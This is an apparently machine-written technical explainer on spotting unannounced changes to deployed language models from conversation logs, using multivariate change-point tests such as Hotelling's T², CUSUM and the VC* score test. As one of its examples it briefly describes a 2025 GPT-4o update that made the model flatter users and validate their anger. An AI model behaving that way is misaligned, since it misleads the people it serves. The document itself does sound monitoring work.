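# Detecting silent changes in a deployed model with multivariate change-point tests and a pre-change baseline

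## Silent model changes and the basics of change-point testing

A silent change is an unannounced change to a deployed AI model, its system prompt or its serving software that shifts the model's outputs. The system prompt is the set of instructions that an operator places before every conversation, and the serving software runs the model and routes requests to it. A provider may retrain a model, compress it to save money, edit one line of its prompt or move it to different chips without changing the service's name or address. Anyone who has logs of conversations with the model can search them for such a change using methods from change-point detection, the branch of statistics concerned with finding when a series of measurements starts to follow a different distribution.

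These tools are hard to apply to logs, which contain dozens of correlated measurements but often only a few weeks of daily data. Psychiatrists who monitor patients through their smartphones have the same problem. *Variance component score test for multivariate change point detection* (Martin, Brook and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for them, VC*, which estimates normal behaviour only from the days before the suspected change. Whether this approach suits a deployed language model is an open question.

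Silent model changes matter to three groups, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Developers build products on a model and want no sudden regressions, researchers want to reproduce their experiments, and regulators assess a model once and then assume that the provider keeps serving the same one. Developers are often the first affected, because they tune their prompts to one model, and those prompts can fail on a slightly different one.

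### Documented cases

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, went through three such changes in 2025. An xAI co-founder said that a rogue employee altered the system prompt in February, and Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. On 14 May someone altered the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary or the names of a streaming service. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Late on 7 July, a code update pulled deprecated instructions into the prompt, and Grok posted antisemitic replies. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes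 for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI had promised after the May incident to publish its system prompts, but Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about such releases, could not find one of the sentences that xAI blamed for the July failure in the published history, so monitoring the outputs is still necessary when a company publishes its prompts.

Anthropic's problems in the same summer developed more slowly and were less pronounced. One bug degraded a small percentage of requests to its model Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with more impact from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. At first the effect looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Detailed user reports helped to isolate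 the bugs, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Anthropic's postmortem, as cited in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a planned update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that unexpectedly made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good, but none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It patched the system prompt that night and started a full rollback on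 Monday. A developer's logs for that week would therefore contain three changes, which were the original update, the prompt patch and the rollback.

Statistically, these cases differ mainly in how far they move a daily average. The effects of the Grok prompts showed up in replies to unrelated questions. The Anthropic bugs did not affect most requests, so averaging dilutes their effect. Suppose a bug raises the share of garbled replies from 1% to 11% on the requests it affects. The overall share rises to 2.6% if the bug affects 16% of requests, but only to 1.1% if it affects 1% of them, an increase few people would notice on a chart.

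### From logs to observations

Testing for a change requires first turning text into numbers. A program or a second model scores each interaction on measures such as whether the model refused, how long the reply is, how positive its tone is and how varied its vocabulary is. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) used scores of this kind, some from a sentiment dictionary and some from a word-counting program developed by psychologists, to tell language models apart by their text. Agent logs provide other quantities. For *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), benvanik, a user of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude analyse 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are the model's requests to do things such as read a file or run a command.

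Averaging each score over a day gives one number per metric per day. With p behavioural metrics, the observation for day t is a vector $y_t$ of p numbers, and T days of data form a table with T rows and p columns.

A million chats may shrink in this way to 30 observations, which looks like a waste. The reason for accepting it is that chats from the same day are not independent evidence about whether the model differs from one day to the next. They share a weekday, a mix of users and whatever was in the news. If n chats go into a daily average, the variance of that average is roughly

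$$\sigma_{\text{day}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{chat}}^2}{n},$$

where the first term is the variation that all chats of a day have in common and the second is the sampling noise of individual chats. Take a refusal rate of 4% and a million chats spread evenly over 30 days. Sampling noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.11 percentage points. If the common variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it dominates, and ten times the traffic would cut the sampling noise to 0.03 points without touching the 0.5.

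Splitting the log by hour instead of by day gives 720 rows rather than 30, but neighbouring hours are similar, so the extra rows add much less information than independent rows would. A provider can avoid this problem by running the old and new versions side by side on the same day, which cancels the variation they share, but an outside observer of a silent change cannot make that comparison.

### What a test decides

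The mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ describe normal behaviour. The mean vector contains the expected value of each of the p metrics. The covariance matrix is a p × p matrix that has the variance of each metric on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of metrics elsewhere. Covariance measures how far two metrics rise and fall together. The baseline consists of the estimates of μ and Σ before any change.

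The null hypothesis is that all T observations come from one distribution, with a single mean μ and covariance Σ. The alternative is that observations from some candidate change point k onward follow a different distribution, for instance one with mean μ + β, where β lists the shift in each metric. The m = T − k + 1 observations from day k to day T then provide the evidence. This null hypothesis is about the metrics, whereas Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, who query models directly, define theirs in terms of the model's parameters. Theirs is a stricter claim, which can be tested only indirectly from logs.

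A test reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, and rejects the null hypothesis when that number passes a threshold. Its power is the probability that it detects a change that did occur. Lowering the threshold increases power but also causes more false alarms. For a single test, the usual measure of false alarms is their probability α, often 5%. For a monitor that runs every day, a more informative measure is the average run length, the expected number of observations until a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the daily tests are independent, the run length follows a geometric distribution, as in the control charts of *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025), and its average is 1/α. An α of 5% thus means a false alarm about every 20 days.

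Detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. A test on daily averages can't raise an alarm until the day's average is computed. xAI disabled Grok 16 hours after the July update, so a test run at midnight on that day's average would have come too late to help.

Change-point tests can be run offline or online. An offline test searches a finished record for changes, as when looking back over Anthropic's August, and has data on both sides of every candidate. An online test runs again as each observation arrives, so it has only a few observations from after a recent change. Deciding on 10 August whether to open an incident would have required an online test.

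### Why correlated metrics need a joint distance

Testing 50 independent metrics separately, each at the 5% significance level, gives a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Dima and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, here giving 0.1% per metric. This controls false alarms but makes each test much less sensitive. It also doesn't help detect changes that don't show up in any metric on its own.

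Refusals tend to be short, so the average reply is shorter on days with many refusals. Suppose refusal rate and mean reply length have a correlation of −0.8, and both are measured in standard deviations from their normal means. On one day, refusal rate is +1.5 and reply length is −1.5. On another, both are +1.5. Neither metric is unusual on either day, since a normally distributed quantity strays that far from its mean about 13% of the time. But only the first day fits the usual pattern. On the second, the model may have begun to attach long lectures to its refusals.

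A joint distance captures the difference. For two standardised metrics x and y with correlation ρ, its square is

$$\frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The first day scores 2.5, which 29% of normal days exceed. The second scores 22.5, which about one normal day in 77,000 exceeds.

For any number of metrics this squared distance is Hotelling's T², which the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1947 for quality control in manufacturing:

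$$T_t^2 = (y_t-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(y_t-\mu).$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ plays the same role as the ρ terms above. It gives less weight to deviations in which the metrics vary together as they usually do, and more weight to deviations that break this pattern. If the data are normally distributed and the baseline is exact, T² on an unchanged day follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom and mean p, so the threshold can be looked up in a table.

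T² works well for detecting a single outlying day. It does badly at detecting a small, persistent shift because, as *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) notes, it doesn't accumulate evidence over time. It would probably miss a change like the Anthropic bugs of August 2025, which affected a small percentage of requests for weeks.

### Accumulating small shifts

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, fills that gap. E. S. Page introduced it for a single measurement in 1954, and Ronald Crosier extended it to several in 1988. The idea is to add up each day's deviation from μ while subtracting a fixed allowance κ, so that ordinary noise drains away and a steady drift piles up. *Non-asymptotic inference for multivariate change point detection* (2023) sets out Crosier's recursion for standardised metrics. With the covariance matrix written in, it starts from $S_0 = 0$ and computes for each day the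 length of the updated sum,

$$C_t = \sqrt{(S_{t-1}+y_t-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(S_{t-1}+y_t-\mu)},$$

and then shrinks the sum:

$$S_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } C_t \le \kappa,\\[4pt] (S_{t-1}+y_t-\mu)\left(1-\dfrac{\kappa}{C_t}\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The test raises an alarm when the length of $S_t$, measured with $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the same way, exceeds a threshold $h$. Multiplying by $1-\kappa/C_t$ shortens the sum by $\kappa$ without changing its direction.

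If a change shifts the metrics by a joint distance of 1 and there is no noise, T² equals 1 on every day after the change. With κ = 0.5, the length of the CUSUM grows by 0.5 a day and reaches 5 after the tenth day.

Crosier also suggested a simpler scheme that accumulates $T_t$, the square root of each day's T². This scheme ignores the direction of the deviations, so three days that deviate in different directions count as much as three that deviate in the same direction. In the vector version, opposite deviations cancel. A silent change should push the metrics in a consistent direction, which favours the vector version.

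Martin and colleagues note that the CUSUM is sensitive to its tuning and loses power as the number of metrics grows, because every unchanged metric still adds noise to the sum. In their comparison, they set the allowance to √p, which is about 7.1 for 50 metrics. That is roughly the length of one ordinary day's noise, and an allowance that large cancels much of any modest shift. A CUSUM tuned to smaller shifts might have done better.

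### Fifty metrics, thirty days

The example used from here on is a developer who logs p = 50 behavioural metrics and has T = 30 daily observations. On day 30 users are complaining, and the developer suspects that the model changed four days ago. The candidate change point is k = 27, which leaves 26 observations before the supposed change and m = 4 after it, from days 27 to 30. Four days is about as long as the GPT-4o update was out before OpenAI began to roll it back. Martin and colleagues use the same dimensions in one of their simulations. In practice k is unknown, so they compute their statistic for each candidate day in a recent window and keep the largest value. The example fixes k at 27 to keep the arithmetic short.

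Suppose that the change moved each of the 50 metrics by 0.3 standard deviations and, for simplicity, that the metrics are uncorrelated. The squared joint distance of the shift is 50 × 0.3² = 4.5. T² averages 50 on a normal day and 54.5 on a changed one, and the 5% threshold is 67.5, so the test has about a 12% chance of detecting the change on any single day. Averaging the four suspect days before computing the distance cuts the noise variance to a quarter. This raises the shift's contribution to T² from 4.5 to 18, and the chance of detection to about 49%.

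Those percentages assume that the developer knows μ and Σ exactly. In practice, the developer has to estimate 50 means and 1,275 distinct variances and covariances from the same short table that may contain the change. The developer also has to decide which of the 30 days should define normal behaviour.

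## Estimating the baseline only from data before the suspected change

The most direct choice is to estimate the baseline only from days before the suspected change. If the developer suspects a change on day 27, a baseline estimated from days 1 to 26 is centred on the right values whether or not the model changed. If it didn't, the developer has only left four usable days out of the estimate. Including days 27 to 30 would pull the baseline towards the new behaviour if the model did change, hiding part of the shift.

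Leaving the four days out raises the variance of the estimated mean by about 15%, because the estimate uses 26 days instead of 30. That increase is small and known in advance, while the harm from leaving them in grows with the size of the change. But if the model really changed on day 24, a baseline of days 1 to 26 contains three changed days, so VC* uses a new baseline for every candidate date.

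### Fifty shifts, two parameters

Martin and colleagues assume that the days are independent and that

$$y_t \sim N(\mu,\,\Sigma)\ \text{ for } t<k, \qquad y_t \sim N(\mu+\beta,\ \Sigma+\delta I)\ \text{ for } t\ge k.$$

Here I is the identity matrix, so δ is the amount the change adds to the variance of every metric. The null hypothesis is that β = 0 and δ = 0. The model applies to data from which the analyst has already subtracted any weekday pattern, so that a quiet weekend doesn't look like a change.

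For the developer with 50 metrics, the change alone has 51 unknowns, and there are only four days of data from which to estimate them. The classical F-test, which checks whether the regression coefficients β are all zero, loses power as the number of coefficients approaches the number of observations and fails beyond that point, as Goeman (2006) notes in *Statistical methods for microarray data*. No other test performs well against every possible β in so many dimensions either. Goeman therefore chooses which changes the test should detect well and expresses that choice as a probability distribution on β.

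VC* uses β ~ N(0, τI), which treats each metric's shift as a random draw with mean zero and variance τ. Increases and decreases are therefore equally likely, and no metric is favoured. If τ is zero, all the shifts are zero, so testing whether any of the 50 means moved becomes testing whether τ is greater than zero. This reduces the 51 unknowns to two, τ and δ. In the running example, where every metric moved by 0.3 standard deviations, τ would be about 0.09. The distribution only determines how the test weighs possible changes against one another, so using it doesn't require believing that a provider draws its shifts at random.

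A parameter like τ is called a variance component. Goeman developed variance component tests for the same shortage of data in genetics, where researchers test whether a group of genes is related to a clinical outcome and may have more genes than patients.

### The two scores

A score test uses the slope of the log-likelihood at the null hypothesis, so it doesn't need to estimate τ or δ. A steep slope means that raising τ slightly above zero would make the data much more probable, which is evidence of a change. In the genetic model of *A Set-Based Mixed Effect Model for Gene-Environment Interaction*, testing this way avoids an integral with as many dimensions as there are random effects.

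The main text of Martin and colleagues' article gives the likelihood and the general form of the statistic. Differentiating that likelihood gives the explicit formulas. Take μ and Σ as known for the moment, and let

$$S=\sum_{t=k}^{T}(y_t-\mu)$$

be the summed deviation of the m later days. For a given β, with δ = 0, the log-likelihood of those days exceeds its value at β = 0 by

$$\ell(\beta)=\beta^\top\Sigma^{-1}S-\frac{m}{2}\,\beta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\beta .$$

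Averaging $e^{\ell(\beta)}$ over a β with mean zero and covariance τI gives, for small τ,

$$1+\frac{\tau}{2}\left[S^\top\Sigma^{-2}S-m\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1})\right],$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The slope in τ is the score:

$$U_\tau=\tfrac12\left[S^\top\Sigma^{-2}S-m\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1})\right].$$

The first term measures how far the later days deviate from the baseline in total, and the subtracted term is what noise alone would produce on average. The calculation uses only the mean and covariance of β, and Goeman proves that this holds for score tests of this kind in general. Assuming that β is normal is therefore only a convenience, and a β with a few large entries and many small ones would lead to the same formula.

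Differentiating the normal density with respect to δ gives the other score:

$$U_\delta=\tfrac12\left[\sum_{t=k}^{T}(y_t-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-2}(y_t-\mu)-m\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1})\right].$$

The formulas differ only in the order of two operations. $U_\tau$ adds the daily deviations before squaring, so deviations in opposite directions cancel, while $U_\delta$ avoids this by squaring each day's deviation before adding.

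To combine the scores, the test needs their variances and their covariance on unchanged data, which make up the information matrix

$$\mathcal I_k=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-2})\begin{pmatrix} m^2 & m\\ m & m\end{pmatrix}.$$

The statistic for candidate day k is then

$$Q_k=U^\top\mathcal I_k^{-1}U,\qquad U=(U_\tau,\,U_\delta)^\top .$$

This matrix is the expected information. An implementation that uses the observed information, which is computed from the data, would give somewhat different values.

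With m = 1, S is the deviation of a single day, so $U_\tau$ and $U_\delta$ are equal. All four entries of the matrix are then equal, and it has no inverse. The underlying problem is that we can't tell from one unusual day whether the mean has moved or the variance has grown. Martin and colleagues therefore require at least two days of data starting from each candidate day, so the earliest possible alarm is at the end of the second changed day. Their mean-only test uses only $U_\tau$ and would work mathematically with one day.

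### A small case by hand

Inverting the matrix shows what $Q_k$ measures. Write $z_t=\Sigma^{-1}(y_t-\mu)$ for the weighted deviation of day t, and let

$$A=U_\tau-U_\delta=\sum_{k\le s<t\le T} z_s^\top z_t .$$

This quantity compares every pair of later days. It is positive when the days deviate in the same direction and negative when they deviate in opposite directions. The statistic becomes

$$Q_k=\frac{A^2}{\tfrac12 m(m-1)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-2})}+\frac{U_\delta^2}{\tfrac12 m\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-2})}.$$

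Each denominator is the variance of the quantity above it when nothing has changed, so $Q_k$ is the sum of two squared standardised quantities. One measures agreement between days, and the other measures the size of their deviations. If the baseline is exact, the mean of $Q_k$ on unchanged data is 2.

In this example, two uncorrelated metrics have mean 0 and variance 1. On the first of two later days, their values are (2, 1). The table gives the result for three possible pairs of values on the second day, all equally far from the mean.

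| Later day | $U_\tau$ | $U_\delta$ | A | $Q_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 12.5 |
| (−1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | 3 | −4 | 12.5 |

For the top row, S is (3, 3), so $U_\tau$ = ½(18 − 4) = 7. The squared lengths of the two days sum to 10, so $U_\delta$ = ½(10 − 4) = 3. Both denominators are 2, which gives (7 − 3)²/2 + 3²/2 = 16/2 + 9/2 = 12.5.

The bottom row shows a weakness. Its two days disagree, which is the opposite of what a lasting shift produces, yet $Q_k$ is as large as for the two days that agree, because squaring A discards its sign. Verbeke and Molenberghs (2003), in *The use of score tests for inference on variance components*, call the choice between one-sided and two-sided tests crucial and tie it to whether the variance component may be negative. τ is the variance of the shifts, so it can't be negative. δ can be negative within limits, for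 example if a provider began to serve cached answers and the metrics became steadier from day to day. A test that counted A only when it was positive would suit τ better, but it would need its own null distribution. VC* currently uses part of its false-alarm allowance on patterns that no mean shift would cause.

In the example with 50 metrics and four later days, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in every metric raises A by 27 on average, against a standard deviation of 17.3 on unchanged data. It raises $U_\delta$ by only 9, against a standard deviation of 10. Most of the evidence comes from the agreement between days, and it grows quickly because the number of pairs of days grows quickly. On average, A is 0.6 standard deviations above normal after two changed days, 1.6 after four and 3.4 after eight.

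Including $U_\delta$ reduces power somewhat when only the mean has moved. With known, uncorrelated and equally variable metrics, the test based on $U_\tau$ alone is equivalent to the T² test on the average of the four days, which had a 49% chance of detection. The full VC* can't exceed 49% for a pure mean shift. In Martin and colleagues' simulations, the mean-only version was the most powerful in most settings when only the mean changed, and the variance-only version was the most powerful in most settings when only the variance changed. The full VC* was close behind in both cases, so a developer who doesn't know which kind of change to expect loses little power by testing for both.

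### Estimating, scanning and shuffling

In practice μ and Σ come from the days before the candidate:

$$\hat\mu^{*}_k=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{t=1}^{k-1}y_t,\qquad \hat\Sigma^{*}_k=\frac{1}{k-2}\sum_{t=1}^{k-1}(y_t-\hat\mu^{*}_k)(y_t-\hat\mu^{*}_k)^\top .$$

With 26 days and 50 metrics the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so VC* needs regularisation, controlled by a parameter φ.

This choice of days departs from the usual method for score tests. Goeman plugs in the estimates of μ and Σ that are best if the null hypothesis is true, which means using all T days. Goeman proves that when the baseline is known, a score test of τ alone has the best possible power for small shifts, averaged over all directions in which the metrics could move. That guarantee doesn't extend to a test with an estimated baseline, so VC* has to be justified by how well it performs.

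The scan for the largest $Q_k$ covers every k from T − db to T − 1, where db is the number of days to look back. With db = 7 on day 30, the candidates are days 23 to 29. As k increases, the baseline grows from 22 days to 28, and the number of days from k to T falls from eight to two. Martin and colleagues kept at least seven days in every baseline on their smartphone data, so testing could begin on day 9 with a single candidate, day 8.

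After a detection, they deleted the days before the change point and started again from the change point. This works well for a model that changes once. But a test that had caught the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have been collecting its new baseline while OpenAI patched the prompt and rolled the update back.

The threshold can't come from a chi-squared table. Goeman warns that statistics of this type generally don't follow a textbook distribution. A short baseline adds to the problem because the error in the estimated mean is the same for every later day, so it looks like a small shift that all of them share. With 26 baseline days and 50 metrics of variance 1, this error adds 50/26, or about 1.9, to each of the six pairs in A. That raises A by 11.5, two-thirds of its standard deviation, even when the model hasn't changed.

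VC* instead gets its null distribution by shuffling the order of the days. Shuffling removes any real change point but keeps each day's metrics together, which preserves the correlations between them. The program recomputes the baseline and the statistic for thousands of shuffles, and the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the statistic is at least as large as in the true order. An alternative is to simulate normal data from the estimated baseline.

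Shuffling has two drawbacks here. If the model did change, the shuffled pool still includes the changed days, so the change affects the null distribution even though it doesn't affect the baseline. This can increase the variation between shuffles and make the real change look less unusual. There can also be few distinct shuffles, since $Q_k$ depends only on which days count as later, not on their order. With nine days, two of them later, there are 36 possible divisions, so the p-value can't fall below about 2.8%.

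Another problem with taking the largest $Q_k$ is that its values for different candidates are not on the same scale. The error in the estimated mean raises A by 0.25 standard deviations for day 29, and by 1.7 for day 23, which has fewer baseline days and many more pairs of later days. The maximum will therefore tend to fall on early candidates even when nothing has changed. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett, 2026) deals with this by giving each candidate its own p-value from 5,000 resamples and keeping the smallest p-value instead of the largest $Q_k$.

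When the data contain no change, the scan picks dates at either end of the search window disproportionately often, because candidate dates there are less correlated with the rest and have more chances to stand out by luck. A developer who gets a barely significant result dated to the edge of the window therefore should not start looking for what happened on that day.

### When the date is known

If the date of the suspected change is known, the developer doesn't need to scan and can fix k and compare one statistic with its own null distribution. *Non-asymptotic inference for multivariate change point detection* shows how this differs from scanning for an earlier test that resembles VC* but uses the mean of all the data. That test's statistic follows a chi-squared distribution at a fixed k, but taking the maximum over a recent window requires the joint distribution of the statistics for all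 the candidates.

Testing one candidate date instead of several can make detection much more likely. Splitting a 5% significance level evenly over seven candidates leaves 0.7% for each, which lowers the T² test's chance of detection at day 27 in the running example from 49% to about 22%. A scan loses less if it accounts for the overlap between neighbouring candidates, which share most of their later days. By the approximation in the same article, the statistics for candidates with four and five later days have a correlation of about 0.8.

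Makers of wearable devices create the same difficulty as model providers. Quinn, Chung and Glass (2022), in *Automated selection of changepoints using empirical P-values and trimming*, studied Fitbit data from 298 people and found that median deep sleep fell abruptly by five to six hours after 19 July 2017 and later rebounded several times. So many people are unlikely to have changed their sleep at the same time, and Quinn and colleagues attribute the jumps to changes in Fitbit's algorithms. Manufacturers often don't publish the dates of such updates and may not update all devices at once, so the analyst has to search for the dates.

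The date of a change to a language model sometimes becomes known only later. Once Anthropic had identified when its Sonnet 4 bug began, a developer could go back to the logs and test for a change on that date alone, using weeks of data from after it. But the bug's impact grew later in the month, so one date doesn't describe it fully. If a rollout takes several days, leaving those days out of both the baseline and the post-change data avoids mixing the two versions.

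The date must also come from outside the metrics, such as from a provider's changelog or the developer's own record of when the service started returning a new version number. Choosing day 27 because refusals seem to jump there on a chart doesn't meet this requirement, because the developer has already scanned the metrics by eye. User complaints are a borderline case, since users react to the same behaviour that the metrics record.

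### Changes that fit the model and changes that don't

VC* suits a change that moves many metrics a little. A rewritten system prompt could plausibly do this by altering length, tone, vocabulary and refusals together. Martin and colleagues simulated only changes in all 50 metrics or in half of them.

With uncorrelated metrics, the average values of A and $U_\delta$ depend only on the squared length of β, so they are the same whether 50 metrics each move by 0.3 standard deviations or one moves by 2.1. Separate tests are much better at detecting the single large shift. Averaging over the four days and testing each metric at 0.1%, the Bonferroni level for 50 metrics, detects it about 83% of the time but detects the shared shift only 17% of the time. The joint T² test detects either shift 49% of the time, and VC* does so somewhat less often. A score test compared better in Goeman's study, where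 it did about as well against sparse effects as a test based on the single largest effect. But that study used regressions on gene-expression data, where genes are correlated and one gene's effect probably shows up in others too. A developer who especially fears a jump in one metric, such as the rate of leaked personal data, should give that metric its own test.

The statistical model allows only one kind of change in variance, because δI adds the same amount to every metric's variance and leaves the covariances unchanged. If a provider sends a varying share of requests to another version of the deployed model, the daily averages will move along a line between the two versions' typical values, and the metrics on which the versions differ most will vary most. $U_\delta$ would still rise, but the fitted model would be wrong because the added variation would be correlated across metrics and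 larger in some than in others.

Equal shifts and equal variances only make sense if the metrics share a scale. With uncorrelated metrics, a deviation of one standard deviation σ adds 1/σ² to the sum inside $U_\delta$. A refusal rate with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points would count 1,600 times as much as a reply length with a standard deviation of 20 words. Hotelling's T² doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the metrics' units, but for VC*, the developer has to standardise the metrics first.

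Even then, $\Sigma^{-2}$ weights departures from the usual correlations more heavily than the $\Sigma^{-1}$ in T² does. In the earlier example of refusals and reply length, with a correlation of −0.8, T² was nine times as large on the day that broke the pattern as on the day that fitted it. With $\Sigma^{-2}$, the ratio is 81. The heavier weighting helps if the estimated correlations are accurate but does harm if they aren't.

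The statistical model has no parameter for a change in the correlations themselves. Suppose the deployed model's refusals stop being short, so that the correlation between refusal rate and reply length goes from −0.8 to zero while both means and variances stay the same. Both β and δ are then zero, but with an accurate baseline $U_\delta$ would still respond, because days that break the old pattern become common. To the developer, this would look like an increase in variance. However, when metrics outnumber days, Martin and colleagues set all the estimated correlations to zero, and then neither score changes on average. *Testing for the Presence of Correlation Changes in a Multivariate Time Series* describes a permutation test for this kind of change. The test computes the correlations in a moving window and checks whether they vary more than they do in shuffled copies of the data.

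## Estimating the baseline from all the data

A conventional score test estimates μ and Σ from all T days, which for the developer include the four suspicious ones:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}y_t,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\hat\mu)(y_t-\hat\mu)^\top .$$

This is the pooled baseline, and VC is the test that results from using it in place of the pre-change baseline of VC*.

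If the model didn't change, pooling is the better choice because both estimates are unbiased and use every observation. The pooled covariance estimate has 29 degrees of freedom (the number of independent deviations behind it), compared with 25 for a baseline of days 1 to 26 and 21 for the baseline of the earliest candidate in a seven-day scan.

The pooled baseline also doesn't depend on k, so the developer can compute it without guessing the date of the change. Shuffling the days doesn't change their overall mean or covariance, so VC needs only one baseline for the whole test, whereas VC* needs about 35,000 with seven candidate dates and 5,000 shuffles.

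Pooling also suits score tests, which are designed to detect small departures from the null hypothesis. The error that a shift causes in the pooled covariance grows with the square of the shift's size, so small shifts have little effect but large ones distort the estimate substantially.

### The bias theorem

Suppose that the model did change on day k. Martin and colleagues give the bias of both estimates:

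$$E[\hat\mu]-\mu=\frac mT\,\beta,\qquad E[\hat\Sigma]-\Sigma=\frac mT\,\delta I+\frac{(k-1)m}{T(T-1)}\,\beta\beta^\top .$$

The result for the mean is immediate, since m of the T days have mean μ + β and the rest have mean μ.

For the covariance, split each day's deviation from $\hat\mu$ into a systematic part, which comes from the shift, and a random part, $\varepsilon_t-\bar\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is the day's noise and $\bar\varepsilon$ its average over all days. The products of the two parts average to zero, so each part contributes separately. The systematic part is −(m/T)β on the k − 1 earlier days and ((k − 1)/T)β on the m later days. Its contribution to the sum in $\hat\Sigma$ is

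$$\left[(k-1)\frac{m^2}{T^2}+m\frac{(k-1)^2}{T^2}\right]\beta\beta^\top=\frac{(k-1)m}{T}\,\beta\beta^\top,$$

because m + k − 1 = T. Dividing by T − 1 gives the last term of the theorem.

The random part contributes $\sum_t\varepsilon_t\varepsilon_t^\top-T\bar\varepsilon\bar\varepsilon^\top$. The days are independent, so the first term has expectation TΣ + mδI and the second has expectation Σ + (m/T)δI. The difference between these expectations is (T − 1)(Σ + (m/T)δI), and dividing by T − 1 completes the proof.

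In the running example, m/T is about 0.13, and the coefficient c of ββᵀ is 26 × 4/(30 × 29), or about 0.12. Doubling the record to 60 days with eight changed days leaves c almost the same. A longer unchanged history does help. With 90 days, of which four are changed, c falls to 0.043.

### How a shift hides itself

The term cββᵀ inflates the estimated variance in exactly the direction in which the metrics moved. Let D² = βᵀΣ⁻¹β be the true squared joint distance of the shift, and suppose for simplicity that only the mean changed. Replacing $\hat\Sigma$ by its expected value and applying the Sherman–Morrison formula for the inverse of such a sum gives

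$$\beta^\top(\Sigma+c\,\beta\beta^\top)^{-1}\beta=D^2-\frac{cD^4}{1+cD^2}=\frac{D^2}{1+cD^2}.$$

This never exceeds 1/c, which is about 8.4 in the running example. D² there is 4.5, but the measured squared distance is 2.9. A shift with D² = 100 would give 7.7. The bias in the mean reduces the measured value further, because the later days lie only 26/30 of β from the pooled mean. That multiplies the squared distance by 0.75 and lowers the limit to about 6.3.

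The calculation ignores the random error in $\hat\Sigma$. But the ceiling of 6.3 is exact whenever there are few enough metrics for $\hat\Sigma$ to have an inverse. In that case, for any data, the squared distance between the average of the later days and the pooled mean is at most (T − 1)(k − 1)/(mT).

A ceiling on the statistic doesn't necessarily reduce power. If the date is fixed and the test uses T² for the average of the later days, estimating the covariance from all the data rescales the statistic without changing the order of its values. A threshold obtained by shuffling therefore gives the same decisions as it would with a covariance computed separately on each side of k. A threshold from a chi-squared table doesn't adjust for the rescaling.

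VC is more vulnerable because its scores use $\Sigma^{-2}$, which squares the denominator. For uncorrelated metrics with variance 1, the shift's contribution to $U_\tau$ is proportional to

$$\frac{D^2}{(1+cD^2)^2}.$$

This is 1.9 at D² = 4.5, peaks at 2.1 when D² = 8.4 and falls to 0.6 at D² = 100. A drastic change would therefore leave weaker evidence than a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in every metric. Shuffling can't fix this, because the noise in the other 49 directions is not reduced.

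Setting the estimated correlations to zero, as Martin and colleagues do when metrics outnumber days, removes most of the problem for widespread shifts. Only the diagonal of ββᵀ then matters, and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in a metric raises its estimated variance by about 1%. If D² = 100 is spread evenly over 50 metrics, the measured distance is 81 instead of 7.7. If one metric accounts for all of D², the measured distance is still 7.7. This may help explain why VC and VC* have similar power in some of Martin and colleagues' simulations.

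The Hotelling test in those simulations also uses a pooled mean and covariance, so part of VC*'s advantage over it may come from the baseline rather than the score statistic.

### Contaminated reference samples in control charts

Industrial statisticians faced this problem when they began setting control limits from historical records. Before monitoring a process, an engineer searches these records for shifts and outliers, then estimates μ and Σ from the remaining data. Any shift the engineer misses contaminates the reference sample for all later monitoring.

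Sullivan and Woodall showed in 1996 that pooling makes lasting shifts hard to find. Williams, Woodall and colleagues report in *On the Distribution of Hotelling's T2 Statistic* that when such a shift occurs near the middle of the record, T² with a pooled covariance signals less often than its false-alarm rate, and even less often as the shift grows.

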